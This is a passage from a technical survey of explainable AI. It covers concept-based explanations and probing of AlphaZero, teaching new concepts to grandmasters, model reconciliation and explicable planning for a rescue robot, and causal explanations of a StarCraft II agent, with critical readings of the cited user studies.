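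The final version of the search lowers a candidate's probability instead of eliminating the candidate at once, and drops it only when the probability falls below 1%. Suppose a concept holds in 20% of states, its classifier is wrong 2% of the time, and the candidate's probability starts at 50%. If the action works in a state where the classifier does not detect the concept, the probability falls to about 2.5%. Three later successes in states where the classifier detects the concept would raise it to about 72%.

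The system found the expected explanation for every foil the researchers tested, but its confidence varied. For the two Sokoban cost questions, it was above 0.99. In Montezuma's Revenge, it was 0.86 for one foil and only slightly above 0.5 for the other three, whose preconditions, such as "skull not on left", are true almost everywhere. The system rates each candidate concept separately, so ruling out all the others does not raise its confidence in the one that remains. This is sensible if the real precondition may be missing from the list, but with a threshold of 0.6, the system would have withheld three correct explanations.

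The calculation also relies on an accurate estimate of how often each classifier is wrong. High confidence doesn't prevent the misunderstanding over the rolled-up carpet either. If the rescue robot can't cross carpets and its classifier counts them as rubble, the search won't rule out "no rubble".

### What the explanations did for people

Sreedharan and colleagues asked 40 students to choose the more useful of two explanations. Half saw foils from Montezuma's Revenge that failed. One explanation gave the missing precondition, and the other gave only the failed action and the state in which it failed. Nineteen of the 20 chose the explanation with the precondition. They rated the completeness of the explanation they chose at 3.47 out of 5 on average, and some wanted to know what else the character could have done at that point.

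The other half saw Sokoban foils that cost too much, and chose between a concept-based explanation and a list of exact costs for each step. In their main text, the researchers report that 16 of 20 people chose the concept-based explanation, but in an appendix they report 14 of 20. If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur about 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 14 to 6 about 12% of the time. The evidence that people prefer concepts is therefore good for explaining failed actions but uncertain for explaining costs.

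In a third test, students played the version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on the switch before pushing the box, a rule they didn't know at the start. Whenever they pushed too early, the game restarted and they saw an explanation. One group learned which precondition was missing. The other saw a saliency map made with a version of Greydanus and colleagues' method, and the highlighted area always included the switch. The researchers told this group that an AI agent would focus on the highlighted parts.

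They collected 60 responses and discarded 12 from people who had not reported looking at the explanation.

| Explanation | People | Average time | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.021 for time and 0.038 for steps). The result supports the view that pointing leaves the listener with more to work out. However, the two explanations contained different information. Anyone who learns that pushing requires the switch to be on has almost solved the puzzle. The saliency map showed what affected an agent's estimate of how well it was doing, not why the push failed. A fairer comparison would have shown the second group one clip of a push failing with the switch off and another of a push working with the switch on.

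### Concepts a system represents but may not use

The precondition search tests whether an action works, and it can succeed even if nothing in the agent corresponds to a skull. It can therefore justify jumping over the skull without showing what led the agent to jump. Researchers have to look inside the agent to find that out.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) looks for human concepts in DeepMind's chess program, which learned by playing against itself, without using human games. AlphaZero has a neural network that estimates how good each move is and who is likely to win, and a search procedure that uses those estimates to look ahead. The paper studies only the network.

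As the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*. The researchers trained a *linear probe* to predict a concept from a layer's activations z:

g(z) = w · z + b

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and training penalises it for using many activations. For yes-or-no concepts, another function turns the total into a probability. The researchers tested 116 concepts of their own and parts of the scoring system in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others.

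A probe might succeed because the concept is obvious from the board, so they also tried to predict each concept from the raw input and from an untrained network. Many concepts, including whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, were hard to predict from either but easy from the trained network. For many concepts, the probes did poorly until the network had trained for about 32,000 steps, then improved quickly.

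The probes' errors could also be informative. The researchers looked at the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score was most wrong. In all 12 where it favoured White more than Stockfish did, Black was about to lose its queen in an exchange. They suspect that AlphaZero's network already accounts for the capture, whereas Stockfish handles such captures in its search. If so, the two programs' scores measure slightly different things.

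A successful probe shows that a network contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues examined this by predicting AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from several Stockfish concepts at once. One of these, *imbalance*, adjusts the value of the pieces for the combination each side has. A probe could predict imbalance from the early layers but not from the last layer before the network's outputs, and imbalance contributed almost nothing to predicting the evaluation. A program that used the early probe to explain an evaluation might mention imbalance, and the explanation would probably be unfaithful.

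The second test is also correlational. If king safety helps predict the evaluation, the network may be using king safety or something that usually accompanies it.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, intervened directly. They represented a concept as a direction v in the space of activations and pushed the activations towards it:

z̃ = (1 − α)z + αβ (‖z‖ / ‖v‖) v

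Here α and β control the size of the push. If the network uses the concept, the push should change its moves. The researchers tested this on puzzles grouped by strategic theme, with 100 positions per theme. Amplifying a theme's concept made AlphaZero's network better at solving that theme's puzzles. The improvement was largest for concept vectors that had predicted the concept accurately in new positions.

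This is better evidence that AlphaZero uses the concept than a probe can provide, because the researchers changed the concept and observed the effect. It shows that the direction can influence moves in general. To explain a particular move, they would also have to remove the concept in that position and see whether AlphaZero still chose the move.

Another problem is that using different sets of examples to define concepts can lead to inconsistent conclusions about which concepts matter. Schut and colleagues cite Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) for this finding. In the robot's case, an engineer who trained the "rubble" classifier on photographs of broken concrete might conclude that rubble explains the detour, while another who used photographs of fallen plaster might not.

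### Teaching a concept that has no name

All the methods so far start with concepts that people can already describe. McGrath and colleagues also searched AlphaZero's activations for recurring patterns without specifying concepts in advance, and could not explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers. If such patterns influence AlphaZero's moves, an explanation limited to existing chess terms will be incomplete.

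In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract concepts that people lack and teach them to grandmasters. They define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" that someone can pass on to another person or program to help it solve a task.

One of their examples shows how subtle such a concept can be. The grandmaster who saw the position chose to develop White's bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 first. If Black drives it away by moving a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3. This seems to waste a move, but the pawn's advance has weakened the defences around Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

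To find concepts of this kind, the researchers started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. They then compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search favoured with lines it rejected. For each comparison, they looked for a vector v that scores the chosen line at least as high as the rejected one at every step t:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every t

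Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the chosen and rejected lines. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the sizes of the vector's entries, favours concepts that involve few activations. If the activations at one step are (4, 1, 2) in the chosen line and (1, 1, 3) in the rejected one, v = (1, 0, 0) satisfies the inequality because it gives scores of 4 and 1, but (0, 0, 1) gives 2 and 3 and fails. A vector of zeros would satisfy every inequality, so a working version must also exclude it. When a plan's purpose is to prevent something, the researchers reverse the inequality.

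This procedure is contrastive because the rejected lines serve as foils. It also produces many vectors that are useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters.

The first was whether another program could learn the concept. They chose an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions, trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the cases they show, it improved much more with the concept's examples. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

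The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the originals. But human games only show what people have played, and a grandmaster may understand an idea well yet rarely get the chance to use it.

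Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in three phases. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles along with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers did not name or describe the concepts, or tell the grandmasters which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

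| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for that average, but with eight gains, three ties and two losses, an average of 0.85 must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is therefore less certain than the paper's figure suggests, but still unlikely to be due to chance alone.

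What the grandmasters learned is less clear. The test with the early version of AlphaZero included training on random positions as a comparison, but no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero games. The grandmasters may have learned only that AlphaZero often plays surprising moves, and then looked for them in the final phase. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players already look for such moves, so a reminder would affect them less than it would affect weaker players. A control group would have settled the question, but few players are strong enough to take part.

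The scoring could also have missed some learning. In the 2023 version of the paper, Schut and colleagues note that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final phase and then chose another. They also describe one grandmaster who apparently failed to learn a concept that involved giving up material to gain space. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first-phase puzzle but rejected it in a later puzzle because the opponent could keep the extra material. Human players learn early to count material, and four examples may not be enough to overcome that habit.

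In terms of medium, this teaching was a pointing explanation. The grandmasters saw positions and sequences of moves and had to work out for themselves what the examples had in common. They were unusually well prepared for this because they could read the moves fluently and recognise most of the ideas. The rescue commander would probably learn much less from four recordings of the robot's detours.

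The researchers also tried to describe the new concepts by measuring how they relate to familiar ones. The concept behind the bishop's detour, for example, was linked to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. They admit that these descriptions may be incomplete, and that a truly new concept may need a new word. The study didn't ask the grandmasters to coin one. It would be useful to know whether they could pick out new positions where the concept applies, and whether two of them would pick the same ones. That would show whether they had learned a shared concept, which matching AlphaZero's moves does not show.

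### Agents built around concepts

Engineers can also build an agent that has to make its decisions in human concepts, instead of explaining a finished system. In this design, called a *concept bottleneck*, the agent first works out which concepts hold and then chooses an action from those answers alone. A rescue robot's policy, for example, would receive answers such as "rubble ahead: yes" and "battery low: no", but not the camera image. An engineer could test whether the robot uses a concept by changing the answer for that concept and seeing whether the action changes.

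One weakness of the design is that the answers can carry hidden information if they are probabilities rather than a plain yes or no. A "rubble" score of 0.7 instead of 0.8 might come to indicate smoke, and the robot's explanation would then mention rubble when the real reason was smoke.

The other weakness is that the robot must treat any two situations with the same answers alike. If smoke matters and no concept covers it, the robot will take the same action in a clear corridor and a smoky one. Adding every possible concept would make the agent slow to train and hard to understand. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore proposes selecting concepts by their relevance to the agent's decisions rather than by how well they predict. Wall colour may be easy to recognise but never affect the best action, while a blocked exit is rare but changes the route.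 The paper uses the theory of *state abstraction*, which studies what an agent loses by treating different states as the same, to give guarantees on how well the agent can perform with the selected concepts.

Someone still has to supply the concepts and label examples of them. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises concept-based methods for requiring this work, and for not connecting their explanations to concrete experiences from training. It proposes explaining behaviour with *prototypes*, representative examples chosen from the agent's own experience. Other researchers want to discover concepts automatically, and *Escaping Local Views* (2026) applies this idea to groups of agents that learn together.

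Prototypes save the work of labelling but, like other pointing explanations, leave the viewer to figure out what the examples have in common. If the robot also uses the word "rubble", the commander knows what to look for in the examples and can see whether one of them shows a carpet instead.

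## Explaining by correcting the listener's model

Even if the commander and the robot mean the same thing by "rubble", they can disagree about where the rubble is. Her floor plan shows a clear corridor, so the robot's detour looks like a mistake. *Model reconciliation* explains a plan by correcting the listener's mistaken beliefs, such as her belief that the corridor is clear. It assumes that the two share a vocabulary.

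### From soliloquy to reconciliation

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposed the idea as an alternative to how earlier planning programs explained themselves. Those programs used their own description of the task to show that a plan was correct and why they had chosen it. The paper calls this a "soliloquy" because it ignores what the listener believes. The rescue robot could show that every step of its detour is possible and that no other route is better. The argument would be sound, but the commander would remain unconvinced because her floor plan shows the corridor.

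An engineer who knows the robot's model may need nothing more, but other listeners may be wrong about the current situation, the robot's goal, or what its actions require and cost. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that a plan needs no explanation if it is the best one in the listener's model. If the plan is best in the robot's model but not in the listener's, the robot should correct the listener's model so that the plan is best there too.

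### The problem and the search

Let M^R be the robot's model of the task and M^H the human's. Each contains a starting state, a goal and a set of actions with their preconditions, effects and costs. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, or infinity if π doesn't reach the goal, and C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M. The robot's plan π* is optimal in its own model, so C(π*, M^R) = C*(M^R), but it may not be optimal in M^H.

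An explanation E is a set of changes to the human's model. It is *complete* if the plan is optimal in the changed model M̂:

C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂), where M̂ = M^H + E.

The 2017 paper also counts a set of changes as an explanation if it narrows the gap between the cost of the robot's plan and the cost of the best plan in the human's model, even if it does not close it.

The program compares the two models by breaking each into separate statements, such as "the robot starts in the hall" or "moving requires a tucked arm". Each change adds or removes one statement and must bring the human's model closer to the robot's, so the robot cannot make corrections that contradict its own model.

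The program then searches for the shortest complete explanation:

1. Start with the human's model and no changes.
2. Take the model with the fewest changes so far and find the best plan in it.
3. If the robot's plan costs no more than that plan, stop and report the changes.
4. Otherwise, create a new model for each further correction, add these models to the queue, and return to step 2.

The program can save time by considering only corrections to actions in the robot's plan or in the plan that currently looks best, because no other correction can change how those two plans compare.

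### Four routes and five facts

Suppose the cost of a route is the number of minutes it takes. The commander's floor plan implies that the corridor takes 4, the stairs 6 and the detour 7. The robot knows five things that she doesn't:

- (a) Rubble in the corridor adds 5 minutes, because the robot would have to clear it.
- (b) The stairs have collapsed.
- (c) A door that is on none of the routes is locked.
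- (d) A fallen wall has opened a shortcut that would take 3 minutes.
- (e) The far end of the shortcut is flooded, and the robot can't get through.

The 7-minute detour is the best route in the robot's model, where the corridor takes 9 minutes and the stairs and the shortcut are impassable. The commander's model has a route 3 minutes faster than the detour.

The simplest explanation is the *full patch*, which consists of all five differences. It is complete and easy to compute, but the commander has to read about a locked door that is irrelevant to the route.

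A *plan patch* contains only the differences that concern actions in the plan. None of the five facts concerns the detour, so the plan patch here is empty. The commander already knew that the robot could take the detour and how long that would take. She doubted that it was the best route, and an empty patch doesn't show her that it is.

A *minimally complete explanation* is the shortest one that makes the plan optimal in the listener's model. The table shows what her model implies after she learns different facts.

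| What she has learned | Corridor | Stairs | Shortcut | Detour | Detour looks best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 6 | Unknown to her | 7 | No |
| a | 9 | 6 | Unknown to her | 7 | No |
| a, b | 9 | Closed | Unknown to her | 7 | Yes |
| a, b, d | 9 | Closed | 3 | 7 | No |
| a, b, e | 9 | Closed | Unknown to her | 7 | Yes |
| a, b, d, e | 9 | Closed | Closed | 7 | Yes |

At first the corridor looks best to her, and (a) is the only fact that affects either the corridor or the detour. Once the program adds (a), the stairs look best, and (b) rules them out. The minimally complete explanation is therefore (a) and (b), which the program finds after examining three models. Without the shortcut in the search, it might have to examine 16: her original model, five with one correction and ten with two.

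Suppose she then sees the fallen wall in a photograph taken from a helicopter. She learns (d) but not (e), so she thinks the robot could reach the casualty in 3 minutes. The detour now looks 4 minutes too long, which is worse than before the robot explained anything. Everything the robot told her was true, but she may well feel misled. Chakraborti and colleagues compare minimal explanations to teaching Newtonian physics in school and leaving Einstein for college. This is reasonable as long as nobody needs the missing part before then.

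A *minimally monotonic explanation* is the shortest one that remains complete whichever of the other differences she learns later. Here it consists of (a), (b) and (e). The robot can leave out the fallen wall, but it must say that the area behind it is flooded.

To find this explanation, the program starts from the robot's model and looks for the largest set of facts the robot can safely leave out. The robot can leave out (c), (d) or both. Leaving out (d) and (e) together would do no harm at first, but if the commander then learned (d), she would be missing only (e), and the detour would look wrong. So the program rejects every set that contains (e).

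The commander can also name her foil. If she asks "why not the corridor?", the robot only has to show that the detour is no worse than the corridor, so (a) is enough. If she then asks about the stairs, the robot can add (b). Answering one foil at a time saves effort if she never thinks of the stairs, but if she thinks of them after the robot has stopped at (a), the detour will look like a mistake again.

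In this example, the monotonic explanation adds one fact to the minimal one, but the two can also have nothing in common. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with a real robot, Fetch, which has to tuck its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. An operator who knows none of this sees the robot tuck its arm before carrying a block across a room and thinks the tuck is pointless.

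The minimal explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. If the operator later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, she will think the plan is missing a step to lower it. The monotonic explanation is that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. This justifies the plan whatever the operator later learns about the robot's model, even though it omits the requirement that the arm be tucked.

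### How hard it is to find the shortest explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the searches on standard planning problems by deleting random preconditions and effects from a copy of the planner's model and treating the copy as the human's model. In a block-stacking domain with ten such differences, minimal explanations needed two or three corrections and monotonic ones three to five. In a delivery domain with five differences, both kinds needed four or five, so the robot had to correct nearly every difference.

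The search also slows down quickly as the number of differences grows. For one block-stacking problem, finding the minimal explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* proves that a yes-or-no version of the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe makes it harder than the better-known NP-complete problems. It is hard because a program has to find a set of corrections and also rule out every rival plan.

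Chakraborti and colleagues also tried a faster search that doesn't check whether the plan is optimal. It accepts a set of corrections if the plan works in the changed model, each of its actions contributes something that a later action or the goal needs, and either the plan's cost has fallen or the plan the human expected no longer works. In two delivery problems, it stopped after three corrections where a complete explanation needed five.

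This shortcut would fail in the rescue example. The corrections never make the detour quicker, and the corridor route still works, though slowly, so the search would reject even the full set of corrections.

### What people did when they had to explain a route

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) compared these theoretical definitions with the explanations people give, in an empirical study also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They recruited students through a department's email list and had usable data from 22. Each student played a robot in a damaged building and explained 12 routes to a teammate whose map was out of date. The students saw both maps and marked changes on the teammate's map to show that each route was correct and the best available.

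Twelve of the students were not told to be brief and mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten were told to use as little information as they could and mostly produced minimally complete explanations. The researchers had expected people to leave out irrelevant details without being asked. They suggest the first group may not have bothered because the maps differed in only a few places and there was no time limit.

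Some students not only marked the map but also compared the route with particular alternatives or added up the costs of both. Others left out facts that the commander could work out by watching. For example, if a robot has already driven through a passage that her map shows as blocked, she can see that it is open. Most students thought map changes were necessary to explain their routes, but they were less sure that they were sufficient.

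This is weak evidence that people spontaneously explain plans by correcting the listener's model. In a later version of the paper with the same title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that they primed the students to mark changes on the map. The study does show that people can find a minimal set of corrections when they try. This is easier on a map, where people can see every difference and compare routes by eye, than it would be if the differences were hidden in the requirements of a robot's actions.

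In a second experiment, 27 people aged 19 to 31 played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's route and decided whether it was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, usually lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. They could also pass without losing points. The explanation was a full patch, a minimally complete explanation or a kind of plan patch.

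People who asked for explanations usually judged the route correctly. But after a full patch or a minimally complete explanation, the correct answer was "optimal", so someone who simply trusted the robot would have done well. Plan patches were a better test because on four or five of the maps (the paper gives both numbers), they showed only that the route was workable, and "workable" counted as the correct answer. Most people chose it, which suggests they noticed that the explanation hadn't shown the route to be optimal. No group judged the same routes without access to explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations improved people's judgments.

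### When the robot doesn't know what she believes

The method needs the commander's model as input, but the robot has no direct access to it. In *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) accept that M^H is only the robot's approximation of what she believes. The approximation may be good in rescue work, where the whole team starts with the same blueprint. It is likely to be worse for a household robot whose owner has never seen a description of what it can do.

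One response, described in Chakraborti and colleagues' survey, is to find an explanation that works for every model in a set. These may be guesses about one person or the models of several people. Suppose the robot can't tell which of the five facts the commander has already heard. Giving her facts (a), (b) and (e) will make the detour look best in every case, because they form a monotonic explanation, which stays complete whichever of the other two she knows. But they won't help if she believes something the robot hasn't considered, for example that a lift is working and would take 2 minutes.

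The commander's question is also a clue to what she believes. If she asks "why not the corridor?", she presumably thinks the corridor is passable and quick. A conversation would reveal more. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single message with an exchange of arguments meant to help the listener understand the decision. The commander might object that her floor plan shows the corridor as clear, which would reveal that the robot has to address the floor plan as well as the rubble.

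*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) shows how to choose which belief to challenge when the robot has only probabilities. Suppose the robot estimates that she would give a report of rubble a 20% chance of being true, but a 90% chance if she stopped believing her floor plan was up to date. The robot should then tell her the floor plan is old. The paper assumes that the robot already has these probabilities and leaves how to learn them to future work.

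*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that it is unrealistic to assume that a robot helping with everyday tasks knows its user's mental model, because describing everything one believes is too much work. In its method, a language model takes the user's question and the robot's own data, such as its list of known objects, and predicts where the user's beliefs differ from the robot's. A wrong prediction can make the robot correct a belief the user never held, which adds an unnecessary sentence, or miss the belief that caused the confusion, which leaves the user confused.

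Krarup and colleagues avoid the problem by turning the user's question into a restriction on the planner's own model and planning again, which doesn't require either side to know the other's model. If the commander asked "why not the corridor?", the robot would look for the best plan that uses the corridor and report that it takes 9 minutes instead of 7. She would learn how much slower her suggestion is, but not that rubble is the reason. She might need to ask a second question, but the robot could answer the first without guessing what she believed.

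The robot's model may also be wrong. If a fire crew has just pumped out the shortcut, the commander might know this before the robot's model is updated. The search would still produce (e), and the robot would tell her that the shortcut is flooded. Chakraborti and colleagues note in their 2017 paper that she can negotiate and have the robot update its model instead, but their search only corrects hers.

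Despite these objections, the original formulation remains the usual starting point. The 2026 review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* describes model reconciliation as making minimal changes that bring the human's model closer to the robot's.

### When she has the facts but can't see the answer

The original method also assumes that the listener can plan as well as the robot can. After hearing (a) and (b), the commander is supposed to compare every remaining route and conclude that the detour is best. A person can easily do this with four routes, but not with the thousands of possible plans in a large logistics problem.

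Sreedharan and his co-authors suggest allowing for a listener who is only nearly optimal. The robot would accept an explanation if it brought the apparent cost of its plan to within some margin δ of the best:

C(π*, M̂) − C*(M̂) < δ

If δ is 2 minutes, (a) alone is enough, because it makes the detour look only 1 minute slower than the stairs. The explanation can also be shortened by comparing the plan only with the few alternatives she is likely to consider. Both changes assume that she won't notice a better-looking route, so a careful commander could find one and reject the detour.

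These adjustments don't help someone who has the right model but can't work out what follows from it. The operators of the electricity network that Fox and her co-authors describe might know every fact the planner uses and still not see why it reverses a current hours before the evening peak. With no differences to correct, the method would produce no explanation. Besides dialogue and simplification, Sreedharan and colleagues recommend showing such listeners an example. They admit that choosing among these approaches systematically would require an accurate model of how people reason, which nobody has.

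The length of an explanation is also a poor measure of how easily the listener will understand it. The search gives every correction equal weight, so "the stairs have collapsed" counts as much as a technical statement about a motor. The designers can assign different weights, but they need a basis for choosing them. Chakraborti and colleagues cite research in which people valued equally short explanations differently. *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?* (2023) tests whether language models can help with a related choice, picking the most likely of several corrected models, since they encode a good deal of common sense about which changes are plausible.

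Someone who asks "why can't you do that?" wants to know why no plan exists, rather than why one plan is best. In *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, Sarwar (2025) uses model reconciliation to answer such questions about systems that combine separate steps with continuous change, such as a robot whose battery drains as it moves. His method finds *irreducible infeasible sets*, which are groups of constraints that can't all hold together but can if any one of them is dropped. If the battery lasts 10 minutes and the only open route takes 12, those two facts form such a set, and the robot would correct whichever one the user had wrong. The user only has to see that the constraints conflict, so there is no need to compare plan costs.

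### Acting as expected

The robot can also do what the commander expects instead of changing her expectations. A plan is *explicable* if it is optimal or nearly optimal in the human's model. The most explicable plan for the rescue robot is to drive down the corridor and clear the rubble. This takes 9 minutes instead of 7, but the commander sees the robot set off along the route she would have chosen.

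The robot could weigh the extra time against the effort of explaining. Suppose the burden each fact places on the commander counts as w minutes of the robot's time. The detour then totals 7 + 2w minutes, because the robot must send (a) and (b), while the corridor totals 9. If w is 0.5, the detour is better at 8. If the commander is so busy that w is 1.5, the detour totals 10, and the robot should take the corridor. The robot may also be able to compromise by taking a somewhat slower plan that needs a shorter explanation.

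The 2018 study included all three kinds of plan:

| Type of plan | Average corrections needed | Average cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable | None | 16 |

Behaving as expected nearly tripled the average cost of the robot's plans, although the averages come from only 40 explicable plans and 25 compromises on a handful of maps. Participants asked for explanations less often when the plan was explicable, but they still did so about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to the effort of checking a route. The second reason counts against the assumption that people plan perfectly, since a perfect planner would have seen that the route was optimal on her map. The exact rates are doubtful because the paper reports 382 plans that needed explanations,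 while 27 people with 12 maps each could have seen only 324 plans.

Sometimes the robot cannot act as the commander expects. If the rubble were too heavy to clear, no plan through the corridor would work. Even if the robot can clear the rubble, acting as expected can fail partway through. The commander expects the corridor to take 4 minutes, so she will probably ask what is wrong when the robot is still there after 8. By then the robot has lost time and has to explain the rubble anyway.

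Surprise may not be the only reason people want explanations. A commander who has to report to her superiors may want an explanation even for a route she expected. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) tested the link in a survey of 33 people, who rated how surprising a kitchen robot's behaviour was and said whether they wanted it explained.

*Legible* behaviour instead deals with uncertainty about which goal the robot is pursuing. As Sreedharan and colleagues describe the original research on robot motion, a movement is legible if it leads an observer to think the robot's real goal is the most likely one. The observer uses the same Bayesian reasoning as in *The Mirror Agent Model*, but her evidence is the robot's movement instead of the cells it highlights. If the left-hand door is the usual way to the casualty and the right-hand door the usual way to a generator,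 a robot heading for the casualty may go left to make its goal clear early, even if that takes slightly longer.

Legible and explicable behaviour can conflict. When a robot arm reaches for one of two cups that stand close together, an observer who knows which cup is the target expects the arm to move straight towards it. To show which cup is the target, the arm may have to swing out to one side, which would look odd to that observer. The rescue commander already knows that the robot is going to the casualty, so she would learn nothing new from a more legible route. She wants to know why the robot chose the route it did.

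Legibility is more useful when people and robots share a space and have no time to talk. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) extends planning with an observer in mind to cases where outcomes are uncertain and observations are incomplete. *Visual Proactivity* (2026) describes an experiment in which people walk among obstacles towards one of several goals, alongside a robot that either reacts to them or anticipates where they are going. One of its hypotheses is that people can understand from the robot's movements alone when it is proposing another route. If so, a robot could suggest a way round the rubble just by setting off that way and waiting, though anyone who followed would still have to trust that the rubble was there.

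## Explaining by causes and expected consequences

The robot corrects the commander's floor plan by saying "There is rubble in the corridor." If it says "The rubble would hold me up for five minutes," she also learns what would happen if it took the corridor. She can work out a consequence this simple herself, but that would be much harder for an action whose benefit comes only after many further steps, such as building a supply depot early in a strategy game for a battle much later.

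When a robot gives rubble as the reason for its detour, it may be making a claim about the building, that any robot that drove in would get stuck. It may instead be making a claim about its own computation, that it predicted it would get stuck and took the detour for that reason. Or the explanation may come from a simpler program that researchers fitted to copy the robot's choices, which might test for rubble where the robot tests for dark patches. The commander can't tell these apart from the wording, which would be the same in each case.

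### A causal graph of a strategy game

A *structural causal model* describes a situation using variables and equations, where each equation calculates one variable from those that influence it. Someone who changes one variable can use the equations to calculate what would follow. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) adapted these models to explain agents that learn by trial and error.

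Their main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, in which players build a base, raise an army and try to destroy their opponent. The agent can build supply depots, build barracks, train marines or attack. Nine variables describe its situation, including how many depots, barracks and soldiers it has.

In an *action influence graph*, an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first affects the second, and each arrow is labeled with an action. For example, the numbers of depots and barracks affect the number of soldiers, but only when the agent trains marines. Chains of arrows end at the variables that earn rewards, which here are the enemy units and buildings destroyed.

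The researchers drew the arrows by hand, and a program learned the equations while the agent trained. At every step, the program recorded the state, the action, the reward and the next state. When the agent built a depot, for example, the program used that record to improve only the equation for how building affects the number of depots. Linear equations were usually accurate enough.

To answer "why did you build a supply depot?", the program starts at the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows to the rewards. Depots allow more soldiers, and soldiers destroy enemy units and buildings. If the chain is long, the program tells the listener only the immediate effect and the goal.

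To answer "why not barracks?", the program works out when barracks would have been the better choice and compares those conditions with the actual situation. In the researchers' example, the agent has one depot, and the comparison case has three. The answer therefore mentions depots and leaves out everything the two cases share, as Lipton's Difference Condition requires. A template turns this into a sentence saying that building a depot is more desirable, to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The sentence omits the numbers. A player who heard "I have one depot and want three before I build barracks" would also know when to expect the barracks.

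These are causes within the game. The arrows come from the researchers' knowledge of the rules, the equations predict the effects of actions, and the program never examines the agent's network. If the agent built depots out of habit, the program's explanation would still be that the agent wanted more soldiers.

Madumal and colleagues tested whether the equations could predict the agent's next action, assuming it would take the action with the largest predicted effect. Their linear equations were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 56.9% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker, whose continuous actions the method can't handle properly. The StarCraft result shows that the agent usually acts as it would if it had those reasons, but doesn't show that it acts for those reasons.

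### What players learned from the graph

The researchers tested the explanations on 120 people in four groups of 30. Everyone watched five 15-second clips of the agent playing. One group got no explanations. The others could ask "why" or "why not" about an action and read the answer beside a diagram. One of these groups learned which variable the action was likely to increase. The other two read causal explanations, one group in an abstract version and the other in a more detailed one.

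Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. They scored two points for a correct prediction, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong prediction.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal, abstract | 10.90 |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 |
| Variable the action would increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The abstract causal explanations did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than naming a variable (p = 0.034). The detailed version did not do significantly better than either. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8 points, so people without causal explanations had learned very little that helped them predict. In half of the tasks, the agent did something new that people could work out by combining chains they had seen, and people did only slightly worse on those tasks.

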